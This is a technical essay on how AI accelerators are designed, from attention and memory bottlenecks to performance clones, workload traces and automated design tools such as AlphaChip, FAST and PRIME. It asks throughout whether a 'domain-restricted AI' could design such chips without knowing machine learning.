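A tile of 128 queries and 128 keys, with d = 128, requires 4 × 128³ matrix operations and 128² exponentials. On the H100, the matrix operations take 2,048 cycles, which is long enough for the chip to finish the exponentials in parallel. On the B200, the matrix operations and the exponentials each take 1,024 cycles, so speeding up the matrix units further would gain little.

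Zadouri and colleagues moved some of the exponentials to the chip's ordinary multiply-add circuits. These circuits split the exponent into a whole number n and a fraction f. Multiplying by 2ⁿ is easy in floating point, because it only changes the exponent bits, and a short polynomial approximates the rest:

2^f ≈ 1 + 0.6951f + 0.2276f² + 0.0771f³

For f = 0.5, this gives 1.41409, and the true value is 1.41421. The error is about 0.01%, far less than the 0.4% that rounding the result to bfloat16 may add. With this and other changes, FlashAttention-4 ran up to 1.3 times as fast as a version of NVIDIA's cuDNN library. NVIDIA has since adopted many of the techniques, and the latest cuDNN is about as fast.

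NVIDIA also changed the hardware so that its next chip, Blackwell Ultra, computes exponentials twice as fast. It measured a gain of about 35% in the forward pass of DeepSeek-V3's attention in FP8. In one FP8 configuration on the newer chip, *FLAMIA* (2026) found that the polynomial now slowed the computation and switched it off.

This episode is good evidence for what a profile can do. NVIDIA's engineers knew far more about attention than any domain-restricted AI would, yet they doubled the speed of the matrix units in the B200 without speeding up the exponentials. A count of clock cycles showed the imbalance, and the remedy was to add more of an existing circuit. Anyone with the formula for attention and typical values of d could have done the same count before the chip was built.

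Rubin, the generation after Blackwell Ultra, can store attention scores in the 2:4 sparse form, keeping two of every four scores, so that the softmax and the second matrix product require less computation. NVIDIA calls one way of using this "simple, safe, and effective", but its announcement gives no test results for models that use it that way. In the four-token example, keeping only the two highest scores gives (160 + 640) ÷ 24 = 33.3 instead of 31.3. Someone has to run the model to find out whether this difference makes its answers worse, because that can't be worked out from the formula.

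### Latent attention and mixtures of experts

DeepSeek went further and changed what its model computes. Dally cites two features of DeepSeek-V3 as arguments against hardwired chips. Each reduces memory traffic or arithmetic, and each produces different output from the design it replaced.

In a standard transformer, attention has many heads, each with its own queries, keys and values, so that the model can look for several things at once. Multi-head latent attention compresses the keys and values of all the heads into one shorter list of numbers, called a latent vector, and caches only that. The table that does the compressing is part of the model, and training adjusts it along with the other weights. Zhao and colleagues report the following cache sizes, with 16-bit numbers:

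| Model | KV cache per token |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (latent attention) | 70 KB |
| Qwen-2.5 72B (groups of heads share keys and values) | 328 KB |
| Llama-3.1 405B (groups of heads share keys and values) | 516 KB |

If the 70-billion-weight model could use a cache as small as DeepSeek-V3's, the B200 could hold 217 conversations of 8,000 tokens instead of 46. Each user would still get about 42 tokens per second, and total output would rise from about 1,900 to 9,000 tokens per second. Rearranging the original model's calculation could not achieve this, because the model needs all the keys and values it stores.

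A domain-restricted AI could see from a profile that the cache was too big, and compression is an obvious suggestion. But there are many ways to compress, and some damage the model. Zhao and colleagues mention one that keeps only the most recent tokens, which saves storage but weakens reasoning over long texts. Comparing outputs on random numbers would not show which methods do damage, since every method changes the outputs.

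DeepSeek-V3 is also a mixture of experts, and uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a small network called a router picks 8 of 256 experts for each token, and one more expert processes every token. Training takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 394 billion for a conventional Qwen model with 72 billion weights and 2,448 billion for Llama-3.1 405B.

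For a single user, this also reduces memory reads. At one byte per weight, the chips fetch 37 gigabytes per token instead of 671. The reduction is smaller for large services because different tokens need different experts. If 100 tokens chose experts at random, the chips would have to read about 96% of the experts in a layer.

The experts are usually on different chips, so the model needs a fast network as well. Zhao and colleagues calculate that, with one expert per chip and a network of 50 gigabytes per second, communication alone would limit DeepSeek-V3 to 67 tokens per second per user. At 900 gigabytes per second, the limit would be about 1,200, though they stress that this figure is theoretical. A profile of an older model would not have shown a designer this traffic.

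DeepSeek adjusted the router to suit its network. It trained on NVIDIA's H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips to comply with regulations. Even so, links within a machine were about four times as fast as links between machines. A token whose eight experts sat on eight machines would have to cross the slower network eight times. DeepSeek made two changes:

- If several of a token's experts are on the same machine, the network sends the token there once and the faster links pass it on. This doesn't change the result.
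- The router may choose experts on at most four machines. This does change the result, because the router can't always pick the experts it would otherwise have picked.

An engineer who knew only networks could have made the first change and proved it correct, but the second required testing the model. Zhao and colleagues say they tested each such technique extensively on small models, then briefly on a large one, and finally combined them all in a single full training run, because full-size comparisons would have cost too much. For FP8 training, they used models with 16 billion and 230 billion weights and found an accuracy loss below 0.25%. NVIDIA also had to rely on training experiments when it worked with 4-bit numbers.

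Multi-token prediction depends partly on knowledge of machine learning. A small extra module guesses the token after next, and the main model checks the guess while it computes the following step, so reading the weights once can yield two tokens. In DeepSeek-V3, the guess is right 80–90% of the time, and the model generates text 1.8 times as fast. Processor designers have long used the same idea in branch prediction, where the processor guesses which way a program will branch and discards the work if the guess is wrong. A domain-restricted AI could therefore easily suggest multi-token prediction, but building a good guesser requires training a neural network.

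### What DeepSeek asked chip designers for

Zhao and colleagues presented their paper at a computer architecture conference, and much of it is a list of requests to chip and network designers. It is close to the kind of brief that a domain-restricted AI might receive. The table gives the main requests that concern AI and the kind of knowledge each depends on.

| Request | Reason | Knowledge needed |
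|---|---|---|
| Add up FP8 products with more bits | Hopper's matrix units keep only 13 fraction bits, which can make the training of large models unstable | Error tolerance |
| Apply block scales inside the matrix units | Hopper has to send partial results to other circuits for scaling | Operation specification |
| Handle network traffic in a separate processor | Communication took up as many as 20 of the H800's processing blocks during training | Workload profile |
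| Let the network copy messages and add up replies | Each token goes to several experts, and the model combines their outputs | Operation specification |
| Compress numbers in the network hardware | Sending tokens in fewer bits saves time | Error tolerance |
| Stack memory directly on the processor | Models have grown faster than memory bandwidth | Workload profile |

Other requests would suit almost any supercomputer. They include better detection of silent data errors, faster links between CPUs and GPUs, and lower-latency switches.

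A chip designer could carry out every item on the list without knowing what a language model is. Blackwell already applies block scales in its matrix units. But writing the list took knowledge of machine learning, and profiling could not have replaced all of it. The request for compression, for example, followed DeepSeek's tests of a format that stores the logarithms of numbers. On models of about 7 billion weights, the format gave better training accuracy than FP8 with the same number of bits, and with 10 bits it was about as good as 16-bit numbers. Converting to and from the format on the GPU added 50–100% to the communication time, so DeepSeek left it out of DeepSeek-V3. Profiling the finished model would therefore not have suggested building a circuit for the format.

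### High-bandwidth memory

Engineers developed high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the most important hardware for decoding, without language models in mind. AMD began the work in 2008, four years before AlexNet, because ordinary memory was using more and more power and taking up too much space. SK Hynix made the first HBM chip in 2013, and AMD began selling the memory in 2015 in its Radeon R9 Fury gaming graphics cards. When the second generation arrived, its expected uses included virtual reality.

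HBM gets its speed from a very wide connection. A manufacturer stacks several memory chips, runs vertical wires through them and places the stack right beside the processor. The first version had 1,024 data wires per stack, compared with 32 on a conventional graphics memory chip. Each wire carried one billion bits per second, giving the stack a total of 128 gigabytes per second. HBM can also use less power because the distances are short.

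AMD's first cards with high-bandwidth memory had four stacks and could read 512 gigabytes per second. The B200 has eight stacks and can read 8,000 gigabytes per second. Doubling the number of stacks accounts for a factor of 2 in this roughly 16-fold increase, and faster stacks account for a factor of nearly 8. A company needs to know something about its customers' programs to decide whether twice as many stacks are worth the money, but memory engineers can make each stack faster without knowing this. Dally's breakdown of NVIDIA's 5,000-fold gain covers only peak arithmetic, so it omits this progress. Bandwidth matters much more than peak arithmetic for decoding, so general improvements have probably contributed a larger share of the gain there than his figures suggest.

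Rubin reads up to 22 terabytes per second using HBM4, the fourth main generation of high-bandwidth memory, which has twice as many data wires per stack as earlier generations. On Rubin, the model from the worked example could write up to 314 tokens per second for one user, instead of 114, with no change to its weights or program. A domain-restricted AI that found a way to make faster stacks would speed up large language models in the same way, even if its developers had asked only for better computer memory.

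Memory makers have also begun to design HBM for AI. In 2021 Samsung announced a version with small AI processors inside the memory, and said it would double system performance and cut energy use by more than 70%. Demand from AI companies now affects everyone who buys memory. Micron says HBM takes about three times as much manufacturing capacity as the same amount of ordinary DDR5 memory, and by early 2026 some memory prices had more than tripled in about a year.

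## Performance clones: designing processors for programs the designer may not see

DeepSeek published what it wanted from chip designers, but most companies keep their software secret, even from the firms that make their processors. Researchers have worked on this problem for about twenty years. One solution is the performance clone, an artificial program that uses a chip's hardware much as the real program does but computes nothing meaningful. An engineer who tunes a processor with a clone is in nearly the same position as a domain-restricted AI, because neither knows what the real program is for.

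### Building a clone

In 2006, Joshi, Eeckhout and colleagues, in *Performance Cloning*, set out to help makers of embedded processors, the chips inside products such as cars and phones. These companies tailor a chip to a few programs, but their customers hesitate to hand the programs over. With a clone, the customer measures the program and shares only an imitation. The measurements cover:

- the mix of instructions, such as additions, multiplications, memory reads and branches
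- the dependency distance, meaning how many instructions separate the one that produces a value from the one that uses it (long distances let a processor work on several instructions at once)
- the stride of each instruction that reads or writes memory, meaning how far it moves between one use and the next
- how often each branch switches between its two directions, which affects how well a processor can guess the next one

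Tracking each instruction's stride separately turns a confusing record of memory accesses into a simple one. *HALO* (Panda and John, 2018) gives the example of a loop that reads one list forwards and another backwards. The program visits addresses 0, 128, 1, 127, 2 and 126, so it jumps by +128, −127, +126, −125 and +124. But the instruction reading the first list always has a stride of +1, and the instruction reading the second always has a stride of −1. In every program that Joshi and colleagues tested, a single stride per instruction accounted for at least 90% of memory accesses.

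A generator then writes the clone. It picks a basic block (a run of instructions that ends in a branch), favoring those the real program runs most often. It fills the block with the measured mix of instructions, links them at the measured distances, and gives each memory instruction its stride. It then picks the next block based on how often each block followed the current one in the real program. When the clone is long enough, the generator wraps it in a loop. The clone needs no input data, because the effects of the original data are already in the statistics.

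Earlier clones imitated the cache miss rate of one chip (how often it failed to find data in its fast on-chip memory), so they became inaccurate when a designer changed the cache. Joshi and colleagues measured only properties of the program itself, so that one clone would work for many designs.

### Ranking designs with a clone

Joshi and colleagues cloned 23 programs, including ones for image compression, speech coding and sorting, and ran the originals and clones on a simulated processor. On average, the clones' speed, in instructions per clock cycle, differed from the originals' by 8.73%, and their power use by 6.44%.

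A designer mostly needs to know which of two designs is better. On 28 caches of different sizes and layouts, testing with the clones gave almost the same ranking as testing with the real programs, and the average correlation between the clones' cache misses and the programs' was 0.93. Joshi and colleagues also made five changes to the processor and compared the effect on each program with the effect on its clone.

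| Design change | Average error in the change in speed | Average error in the change in power |
|---|---|---|
| Double the buffers for waiting instructions | 5.81% | 3.41% |
| Halve the first-level data cache | 1.48% | 0.39% |
| Double the instructions handled per cycle | 5.41% | 4.59% |
| Replace the branch predictor with a trivial one | 6.51% | 1.80% |
| Run instructions strictly in order | 3.26% | 1.22% |

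Doubling the number of instructions handled per cycle made the real programs 1.72 times as fast on average. With an error of 5.41%, a clone's estimate would be about 1.63 or 1.81, and the designer would see a large gain either way. This is good evidence that an engineer can tune a processor without understanding its programs, although nobody in the study designed a whole chip that way.

The clones were less accurate for programs with complicated memory access. The worst correlation, 0.80, was for a typesetting program that needed 66 different access patterns, compared with an average of 18 for the others. *Synthesizing Memory-Level Parallelism Aware Miniature Clones for SPEC CPU2006 and ImplantBench Workloads* (Ganesan, Jo and John, 2010) identified another weakness. Real programs often miss the cache in bursts, and a processor can wait for several misses at once, but the earlier clones spread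 the misses evenly. Adding bursts cut the average speed error from 15.3% to 2.8% on a standard set of demanding programs. The paper also cloned software for medical implants, including two simple neural networks, so a designer could have tuned an ordinary processor for a neural network without knowing what the program was.

Data-centre software is harder to clone this way. For five such workloads, a leading code-cloning method misjudged speed by 42.9% on average. Imitating the data instead of the code reduced the error to 3.2%. Many companies run publicly available programs on private data, so a search algorithm can adjust artificial data until the program uses the processor as it would with the private data. For image recognition, one of the five workloads, the data to imitate was the neural network. The search assembled networks from four types of layer until their performance profile resembled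 the target's. Someone who knew the components of such networks first had to choose the layer types.

### Why a clone can't suggest an accelerator

A designer can change the size of a cache without changing a program's instructions, but an accelerator replaces many of those instructions with a circuit that performs a larger operation. A statistical clone of a neural network would have the right share of multiplications and additions, at the right distances from one another, but they would not form a matrix product. A designer studying the clone would therefore have no reason to build a systolic array. Adding one would not speed up the clone, even though it might make the real program run many times faster.

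The designer also could not have discovered FlashAttention from a clone. A clone of the older attention program would write out a huge table of numbers and read it back, but nothing in the clone would show that the real program could avoid storing the table. So although a clone predicts speed well on ordinary processors, it gives the designer less information than an operation specification does.

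Ren, Ahmed and colleagues similarly argue in *ProxyVM* that clones built from instruction and memory traces don't scale to hardware with many accelerators. They propose a system for cloud providers and their chip vendors that would describe a program as a graph of known algorithms, such as sorting or matrix multiplication. Software at the customer's site would then replace or rearrange the sensitive parts. The graph would give a chip designer something to accelerate, but it would also reveal more about the program.

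ProxyVM would also have to imitate some properties of the data. Many accelerators skip multiplications by zero, so artificial data needs zeros in the right places. Low-precision hardware is harder to account for, because a network may need more passes over its training data and still end up less accurate. A clone that repeats the original number of steps would miss both effects. Ren and colleagues want ProxyVM to reproduce them, but their preliminary results don't test this.

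### Recording AI workloads at Meta and MLCommons

AI companies have mostly shared larger operations rather than statistics about instructions. *Mystique* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that Meta uses to turn its AI programs into benchmarks. The system records every operation in a single step of a program, in order, with its array sizes and number types. It then replays the operations with random numbers in most of the arrays, because the speed of most operations doesn't depend on the values. One exception is looking up entries in a large table, where the values determine which parts of memory the chip reads.

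On four models, the replay's running time differed from the original's by 2.5% to 9.8%, counting only the operations that Mystique could reproduce. In a test with 64 GPUs, a training step took 113.1 milliseconds in the replay and 102.5 in the original. Recordings from one type of GPU also predicted speeds on an older GPU and, for the two models that could run there, on an Intel processor. Liang and colleagues report that Intel, NVIDIA and AMD have used Mystique in their own studies.

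Chakra, a common format for execution traces, extends this idea to the whole industry. It is maintained by MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks. *MLCommons Chakra* (Sridharan, Badea and colleagues, 2026) reports that cloud companies often give selected partners spreadsheets of model parameters under non-disclosure agreements, which makes it hard to reproduce the exact workload. A Chakra trace is instead a graph of computing, memory and communication steps, with their sizes, number formats and order. It leaves out the model's weights, training data and source code.

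The working group has more than 40 members. In MLCommons' *Chakra Comes of Age* (2026), Shashidhar Gandham, a vice president at AMD, says Chakra is driving "crucial roadmap decisions" at the company. So chip companies already plan products partly from records of programs they can't see.

Some findings from the traces required no knowledge of machine learning, and a network engineer could act on them without knowing what the messages contained. Engineers replayed the network traffic of a mixture-of-experts model through real switches and found that two kinds of communication each ran steadily alone but slowed each other down when mixed. A few large data flows triggered the network's congestion control, which then held back many small flows. In a simulation of eight H100 GPUs, faster links eventually stopped helping because the fixed delay of each message made up most of the communication time.

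Deciding what a trace should record still takes knowledge of how the models work. Chakra's developers originally had training in mind, and for inference they had to add details such as transfers of the KV cache between GPUs and the number of tokens each expert receives. Sridharan and colleagues give an example with eight experts that receive 1, 2, 5, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 4 tokens. If the first four experts are on one GPU and the rest on another, the first GPU handles 8 tokens and the second 4. Without these counts, a designer might assume 6 each and underestimate the busier GPU's work by a quarter.

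The engineers who use these traces at NVIDIA and AMD also know a lot about neural networks and can use that knowledge to fill gaps in a trace. So their success doesn't prove that a domain-restricted AI would do as well with the same traces.

### What a trace omits

A trace records a program as it is, including many choices that an AI company might be willing to change. It lists the number formats in use but not how much numerical error is acceptable. Chakra's replay tool can compare how much precision a sum loses in different formats, but it can't show whether the model's answers get worse. A designer also can't tell from a trace which parts of the calculation are optional, such as storing the full keys and values, which DeepSeek's latent attention avoids.

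Traces also go out of date. Liang and colleagues note that a large company may run thousands of AI models, with new ones arriving daily. Meta can refresh its benchmarks automatically, but a chip designed from them will still run programs written later. A trace from a real run also records how engineers divided the work among particular chips, which might be wrong for a new design. Chakra therefore supports pre-execution traces, which describe a model before anyone has fitted it to a machine.

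Designers can enlarge a workload artificially. Panda and John suggest scaling up their memory clones to represent future programs, and the STAGE tool generates Chakra graphs for hypothetical language models. A domain-restricted AI could use such graphs to test a chip on a model ten times larger than today's, although someone else would still have to supply the forecast behind them.

### Whether a profile gives the network away

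Companies want to hide a particular model from chip designers who already know machine learning, whereas the developers of a domain-restricted AI would want to hide machine learning itself. The usual traces are not designed to do that. Their operations are labeled with PyTorch's names, some of which refer directly to neural networks.

Removing the names would help only partly. Security researchers have recovered the layer structure of neural networks from records of their memory accesses. Sridharan, Heo and colleagues (2023) warn in the first *Chakra* paper that a recipient might be able to reconstruct the original model from a shared trace.

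A few summary numbers can reveal a lot about a program. Ren and colleagues ran many small image-recognition networks on an Intel processor and trained a classifier to guess each network's settings. Its only inputs were the rate of mispredicted branches, the rate of cache misses and the number of instructions per batch. It correctly guessed the stride of the sliding window 98% of the time, the number of filters 84% of the time and the number of layers only 53% of the time. The test assumes the observer knows that the program is an image network and which settings are possible. A system that had never encountered neural networks would not have this list of settings to choose from.

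The system could still learn from a detailed trace. A pre-execution trace closely resembles the model itself, so it would give the system the structure of a successful network, but not its weights or any explanation. A training trace would show matrix products, then related products in reverse order, then changes to the same stored arrays. A capable system might infer that the program was adjusting those arrays to reduce an error, which is the basic idea of training.

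Developers could give the designer an artificial trace instead. Meta (2023) planned to add obfuscation so that companies could exchange traces safely, and *LayerDAG* (2024) presents an AI model that generates synthetic workload graphs for this purpose. The model handles graphs of up to 400 nodes, whereas Chakra's traces of Llama 3 70B contain more than 40,000 computing operations per GPU. Better generators may produce graphs that large, but a synthetic graph that preserves the matrix sizes, their order and the traffic between chips would also reveal much of the network's structure.

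People who want an AI chip may not need to make a profile. MLCommons has begun publishing a library of traces from models including GPT-3, Llama, Mixtral and DeepSeek-MoE, and anyone can download a trace and attach it to a design brief.

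## Automated design tools that optimise chips without understanding their purpose

Some design software already takes files much like these traces as input, and Google has tested such software in simulation. Other tools need only a description of a circuit and a way to score each version of it. Google has used these tools on its own AI chips.

### AlphaChip

Late in the design of a chip, engineers must decide where on the silicon each component goes. They start from a netlist, which lists the components and the wires that connect them. The largest components, called macros, are mostly blocks of memory. Signals take less time and energy to travel along shorter wires. Suppose a component has 100 wires to block B and 2 to block C, and the two free positions are 1 and 5 units away. Putting B in the nearer position takes 100 × 1 + 2 × 5 = 110 units of wire, while putting C there takes 502. With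 hundreds of macros, there are far too many arrangements to try them all.

Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google described a tool for laying out chip blocks, later named AlphaChip, in Nature in 2021. It places the macros on a grid one at a time, and a simpler method then arranges the small logic cells around them. The tool scores the finished layout on estimated wire length, congestion and density, and a neural network learns through reinforcement learning to produce layouts that score well. Google first trains the network on older blocks so that it can apply what it learned to new ones. The netlist, which lists a block's components and their connections, contains no information about whether the block will run language models or decode video.

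In 2024 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaChip had placed 10 blocks in TPU v5e, 15 in TPU v5p and 25 in Trillium, the next generation. The wires were 3.2%, 4.5% and 6.2% shorter, respectively, than in layouts by human experts. Google also used AlphaChip on Axion, a general-purpose processor.

Other chip designers have questioned whether AlphaChip is better than older software. For *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues rebuilt the method as far as they could and tested it on public designs. Their version usually did worse than a commercial tool and simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes and mostly keeps the good ones. Igor Markov argued in Communications of the ACM in 2024 that the Nature paper had used weak baselines and published too little data to support its claims.

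Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied the same year in *That Chip Has Sailed* that Cheng and colleagues had skipped the training on older blocks, used a twentieth as many machines to gather experience and half as many GPUs, stopped training too early, and tested on outdated manufacturing processes. The objections are serious, since learning from earlier blocks is the main idea of the method. But Google's figures for its TPUs compare AlphaChip with human designers, so they don't show whether well-tuned annealing would have done as well.

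Whether AlphaChip or its critics are right matters little for a domain-restricted AI, because AlphaChip, simulated annealing and the commercial tool all work from the netlist without using information about neural networks as a workload. If the critics are right, the AI could write an annealing program instead and would not need machine learning even as a technique. However, the gains from these tools are modest, and engineers make all the decisions that suit the chip to AI before the netlist exists.

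### AlphaEvolve and a TPU circuit

AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses a language model to propose changes to a program. An automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. Google applied it to the RTL code of an already heavily optimised arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix unit, aiming to reduce the circuit's area and power without changing what it computes.

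AlphaEvolve found a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits. TPU designers confirmed that it was correct, and Google included it in a forthcoming chip. As an illustration, a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers needs only 9 output bits, because the sum is at most 255 + 255 = 510. A 12-bit output would have three unnecessary bits.

The language model was Gemini, which has extensive knowledge of machine learning, but the task doesn't seem to have used it. Google's synthesis software, which turns RTL code into logic gates and has no knowledge of neural networks, independently found the same improvement later in the design process.

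Knowledge of machine learning would have helped only if Google had allowed the function to change, because a test for identical behaviour rules out any saving that depends on error tolerance.

### FAST

Choosing how many multipliers or how much memory a chip should have requires information about the programs it will run. *A Full-Stack Search Technique for Domain Optimized Deep Learning Accelerators* (Zhang, Huda and colleagues, 2021) describes FAST, a Google tool that takes this information from a file. The file describes one or more neural networks, each as a graph of operations with their array sizes. The user also sets an objective, such as speed per watt of maximum power, and limits on area and power. FAST then produces a design for an inference chip.

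Each trial has three steps:

1. A general-purpose optimiser proposes 16 hardware settings, such as the size of the systolic arrays and the amount of on-chip memory.
2. A simulator looks for a good way to run each operation on that hardware and estimates the time it takes.
3. A solver decides which data should stay on the chip between operations, and FAST calculates the final speed and power.

The optimiser uses the result to choose its next proposal. Zhang and colleagues ran 5,000 trials per experiment, each lasting from ten minutes to two hours. The hardware settings alone have about 10¹³ combinations.

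EfficientNet-B7, an image-recognition network, makes heavy use of depthwise convolutions, in which each output depends on a small window of a single layer of the image. With a 3-by-3 window, only 9 of the 128 rows in a TPU v3 systolic array are used. These convolutions account for 5% of the network's arithmetic but 65% of its running time on the TPU. For this network, FAST chose arrays of 32 by 32, so the same nine rows make up 28% of an array instead of 7%. It also chose 128 megabytes of shared on-chip memory, compared with 16 for each of the TPU's two cores. In simulation, the design delivered 3.9 times the TPU's performance per watt, with both chips on the same manufacturing process.

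Across all the networks in the study, chips that the design tool FAST produced for a single network averaged 3.7 times the TPU v3's performance per watt. This gain follows from array sizes and memory traffic. The comparison favours FAST somewhat, because the TPU v3 can also train networks across thousands of chips and FAST's designs can't.

Zhang and colleagues did contribute knowledge of the networks, though. They first studied why EfficientNet and the language model BERT ran badly on TPUs, then included remedies in the search. One was a version of softmax that keeps a running total, as FlashAttention does. It gave no benefit in the search when enough data could stay on the chip.

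### PRIME

FAST has to simulate thousands of chips for every new set of networks. In *Data-Driven Offline Optimization For Architecting Hardware Accelerators*, Kumar, Yazdanbakhsh and colleagues (2021) tried to avoid this with PRIME, which learns from records of earlier simulations. Each record lists a design's ten hardware settings and either the time the chip took to run a particular network or a note that the design failed. PRIME trains a neural network to predict running time from the settings, then searches for the settings with the shortest predicted time.

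The danger is that the search will find designs unlike any in the records, for which the prediction is far too optimistic. PRIME therefore trains its predictor to minimise:

average squared error − α × (prediction for tempting designs) − β × (prediction for failed designs)

Tempting designs are those the search would currently pick. The two subtracted terms train the predictor to give long running times to these designs and to known failures, and α and β set the strength of these terms. With an ordinary predictor, the search produced a chip that took 375 milliseconds to run the image network MobileNetV2, compared with 207 milliseconds for the chip produced using PRIME.

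The records contained only poor designs, yet PRIME's chips were on average 2.46 times as fast as the best of them. They were also 1.54 times as fast as those from the best method that could run new simulations during its search. But most of the advantage over that method comes from two speech-recognition networks, for which the competing methods stopped finding better designs. On the seven image networks, the average advantage was only about 4%.

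PRIME can also design for a network that is missing from its records. The user describes the network in a few numbers, such as how many convolutions it contains, how large its weights are and how many operations it performs. In one test, Kumar and colleagues asked PRIME for one chip to run nine networks but withheld all the records for two of them. The resulting chip took 366 milliseconds on average, compared with 384 for a chip designed with records for all nine. The difference is probably due to chance, but the result suggests that a very short workload profile can replace thousands of simulations.

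### The cost of designing for the wrong network

These papers can also show how much performance a designer loses by not knowing which network a chip will run. Across five networks, FAST's chips for single networks averaged 2.8 times the TPU's performance per watt. One chip designed for all five achieved 2.4 times, or 86% as much. PRIME's chip for nine networks was on average 82% as fast as chips designed for each network separately, although it was allowed a larger area. It did worst on U-Net, an image network that requires an unusual amount of arithmetic, where it was 58% as fast as the chip designed for U-Net alone.

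A chip can run a network much more slowly if it was designed for a different kind. Kumar and colleagues compared PRIME's designs with Google's Edge TPU, which engineers had optimised mainly for image classification. Under the same limits on area and memory bandwidth, PRIME's chips were about 1.85 times as fast on image-classification networks and 10 to 12 times as fast on the two speech networks. If the factor of 1.85 reflects PRIME's general advantage, the mismatch between the Edge TPU and the speech networks accounts for a further factor of about six. The speech networks have around 20 megabytes of weights and the image networks at most about 6, so they need a different balance of memory and arithmetic.

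*HYDRA* (Lin, Kanani and colleagues, 2026) made the same comparison for three language models, Jamba, Zamba and Nemotron-H. All three combine attention with Mamba layers, which keep a summary of fixed size instead of a growing KV cache. HYDRA simulates packages assembled from small chips, some suited to attention and others to Mamba, and some to prefill and others to decoding. It scores each package by its throughput divided by the delay before the first token.

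| Package designed for | Score on Jamba | Score on Zamba | Score on Nemotron-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Zamba | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Nemotron-H | 0.87 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| Jamba and Nemotron-H | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.92 |
| Zamba and Nemotron-H | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| All three | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.86 |

A score of 1.00 is the best that HYDRA achieved for that model alone. Leaving Jamba out of the design lost none of the possible score, but leaving Zamba out lost about 70% of it. A designer might not have expected this, because all three models have six or seven Mamba layers for each attention layer. When throughput was the only objective, the losses were usually smaller.

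The next table puts the three studies side by side. Each percentage compares a chip with one designed for that network alone.

| Study | Measure | One chip for all the networks | A chip designed for other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Performance per watt | 86% on average | 81–89% on BERT, no loss on the image network ResNet50 |
| Kumar and colleagues | Speed | 82% on average | about 17% on speech networks |
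| Lin and colleagues | Throughput divided by delay | 86–96% | 29–96% |

The figures for FAST in the last column come from running the EfficientNet chip on two other networks. They are rough because Zhang and colleagues report slightly different scores for that chip in different parts of the paper. The figure for Kumar and colleagues is adjusted for PRIME's general advantage over the Edge TPU.

A chip that has to serve several known networks loses roughly 10–20%, about what Jouppi was willing to give up for flexibility when he designed the TPU. A shared chip may also make better business sense, because a company could probably use many more of them. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a shared chip would pay for itself after about 2,800 units, compared with 2,200 to 3,500 for a chip designed for one network.

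Small differences in such studies may only reflect an imperfect search. FAST's EfficientNet chip ran ResNet50 at least as efficiently as the chip FAST designed for ResNet50, so the search for the ResNet50 chip must have missed a better design. Krestinskaya, Fouda and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Hardware-Workload Co-Optimization for In-Memory Computing Accelerators*, found something similar with chips that calculate inside their memory. Designing for four networks together gave better results on all four, including the largest, than designing only for the largest.

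The larger losses occur because specialising a chip often means removing hardware. In *SparseCraft* (Samartha, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), a language model adapted an accelerator to one layer of a neural network with mostly zero weights. It removed the chip's normalisation unit because that layer never used it, which saved area but would harm any network that needs one. The same has happened in industry. *How to keep pushing ML accelerator performance?* (2025) notes that hardware built specifically for convolutions faces critical limitations now that transformers are widespread.

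Designers can reduce the risk by working from a representative sample. *MEDEM* (Qararyah, Maleki and Trancoso, 2026) describes a tool that reads model files and keeps only the distinct layer shapes, ignoring how the layers connect. Networks repeat the same shapes many times. In one example, three shapes accounted for 99% of the multiplications. The tool's designs also beat two established types of accelerator on networks it had not used, including some with quite different structures. Compared with the results on the networks it had used, the margin was smaller against one type and larger against the other. The study did not include chips designed directly for the new networks, so the results don't show how much better a tailored design would have been.

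FAST, PRIME and HYDRA designed chips only for neural networks, and Google's engineers also designed the Edge TPU for neural networks. A domain-restricted AI given only weather models and video games as workloads could therefore lose considerably more than the tables show.

### What knowledge saves during the search

Knowledge can also reduce the number of designs a tool has to try. *Beacon* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of choosing between 324 designs for part of an attention calculation. A language model found the best design in five evaluations, while Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method with no knowledge of chips, needed 86.

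The statistical method tried a chip with many multipliers and too little memory. The poor score did not show which of the two was at fault, so the method avoided designs with many multipliers for dozens of trials. The language model read the simulator's full report, which showed where the time went. Li and colleagues chose this example to illustrate their method, but avoiding wasted trials matters in practice because one evaluation of a realistic design often takes tens of minutes.

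Most of the knowledge in this example is hardware knowledge, which a domain-restricted AI would be allowed to have. Such an AI could read the same report and conclude that a large matrix product needs more memory. The language model may also have recognised the calculation as attention, and it is unclear from the example how much that contributed.

Emani and Manjusha (2026), in *ArchAgent*, tested a planner that relied more directly on knowledge of AI, including that memory bandwidth usually limits decoding. The task was to assemble a data centre from existing chips for a mixture of AI and scientific work. With 100 evaluations, the planner's best design scored 1.93 times as high as a system made only of H100 GPUs. Hill climbing, which makes small changes and keeps those that help, reached 1.65 times, and random search reached 1.51 times.

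Hill climbing achieved about 70% of the planner's improvement with no knowledge of AI. That comparison used one run of each method, and part of the gain came from choosing newer chips. With 50 evaluations, the planner averaged 1.71 over two runs and hill climbing scored 1.61. A planner based on a weaker language model averaged 0.87, worse than the system it was supposed to improve.

### Where a workload becomes necessary

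Shen, Huang and Dong (2026), in *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure*, give a general formula that covers all these tasks. The tool looks for the candidate with the lowest cost among those that meet the requirements:

minimise cost(candidate) subject to feasible(candidate)

Below the level of architecture, a design tool can get nearly everything it needs from the circuit itself. A candidate is valid if it computes the same function as the original or connects the same components, and the tool tries to minimise its area, power or wire length. AlphaChip and AlphaEvolve could therefore work on an AI chip in the same way as on any other chip.

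At the architecture level, a tool can't score a design without a workload, because a chip's speed depends on what it runs. The same 128-by-128 array may be busy on one network and nearly idle on another. But the tool can get the workload from a file. FAST reads a graph of operations, MEDEM reads a list of layer shapes, and PRIME reads a few numbers for each network. These inputs all belong to the operation specification or the workload profile, so a domain-restricted AI could use such tools, or write its own, if someone supplied the file.

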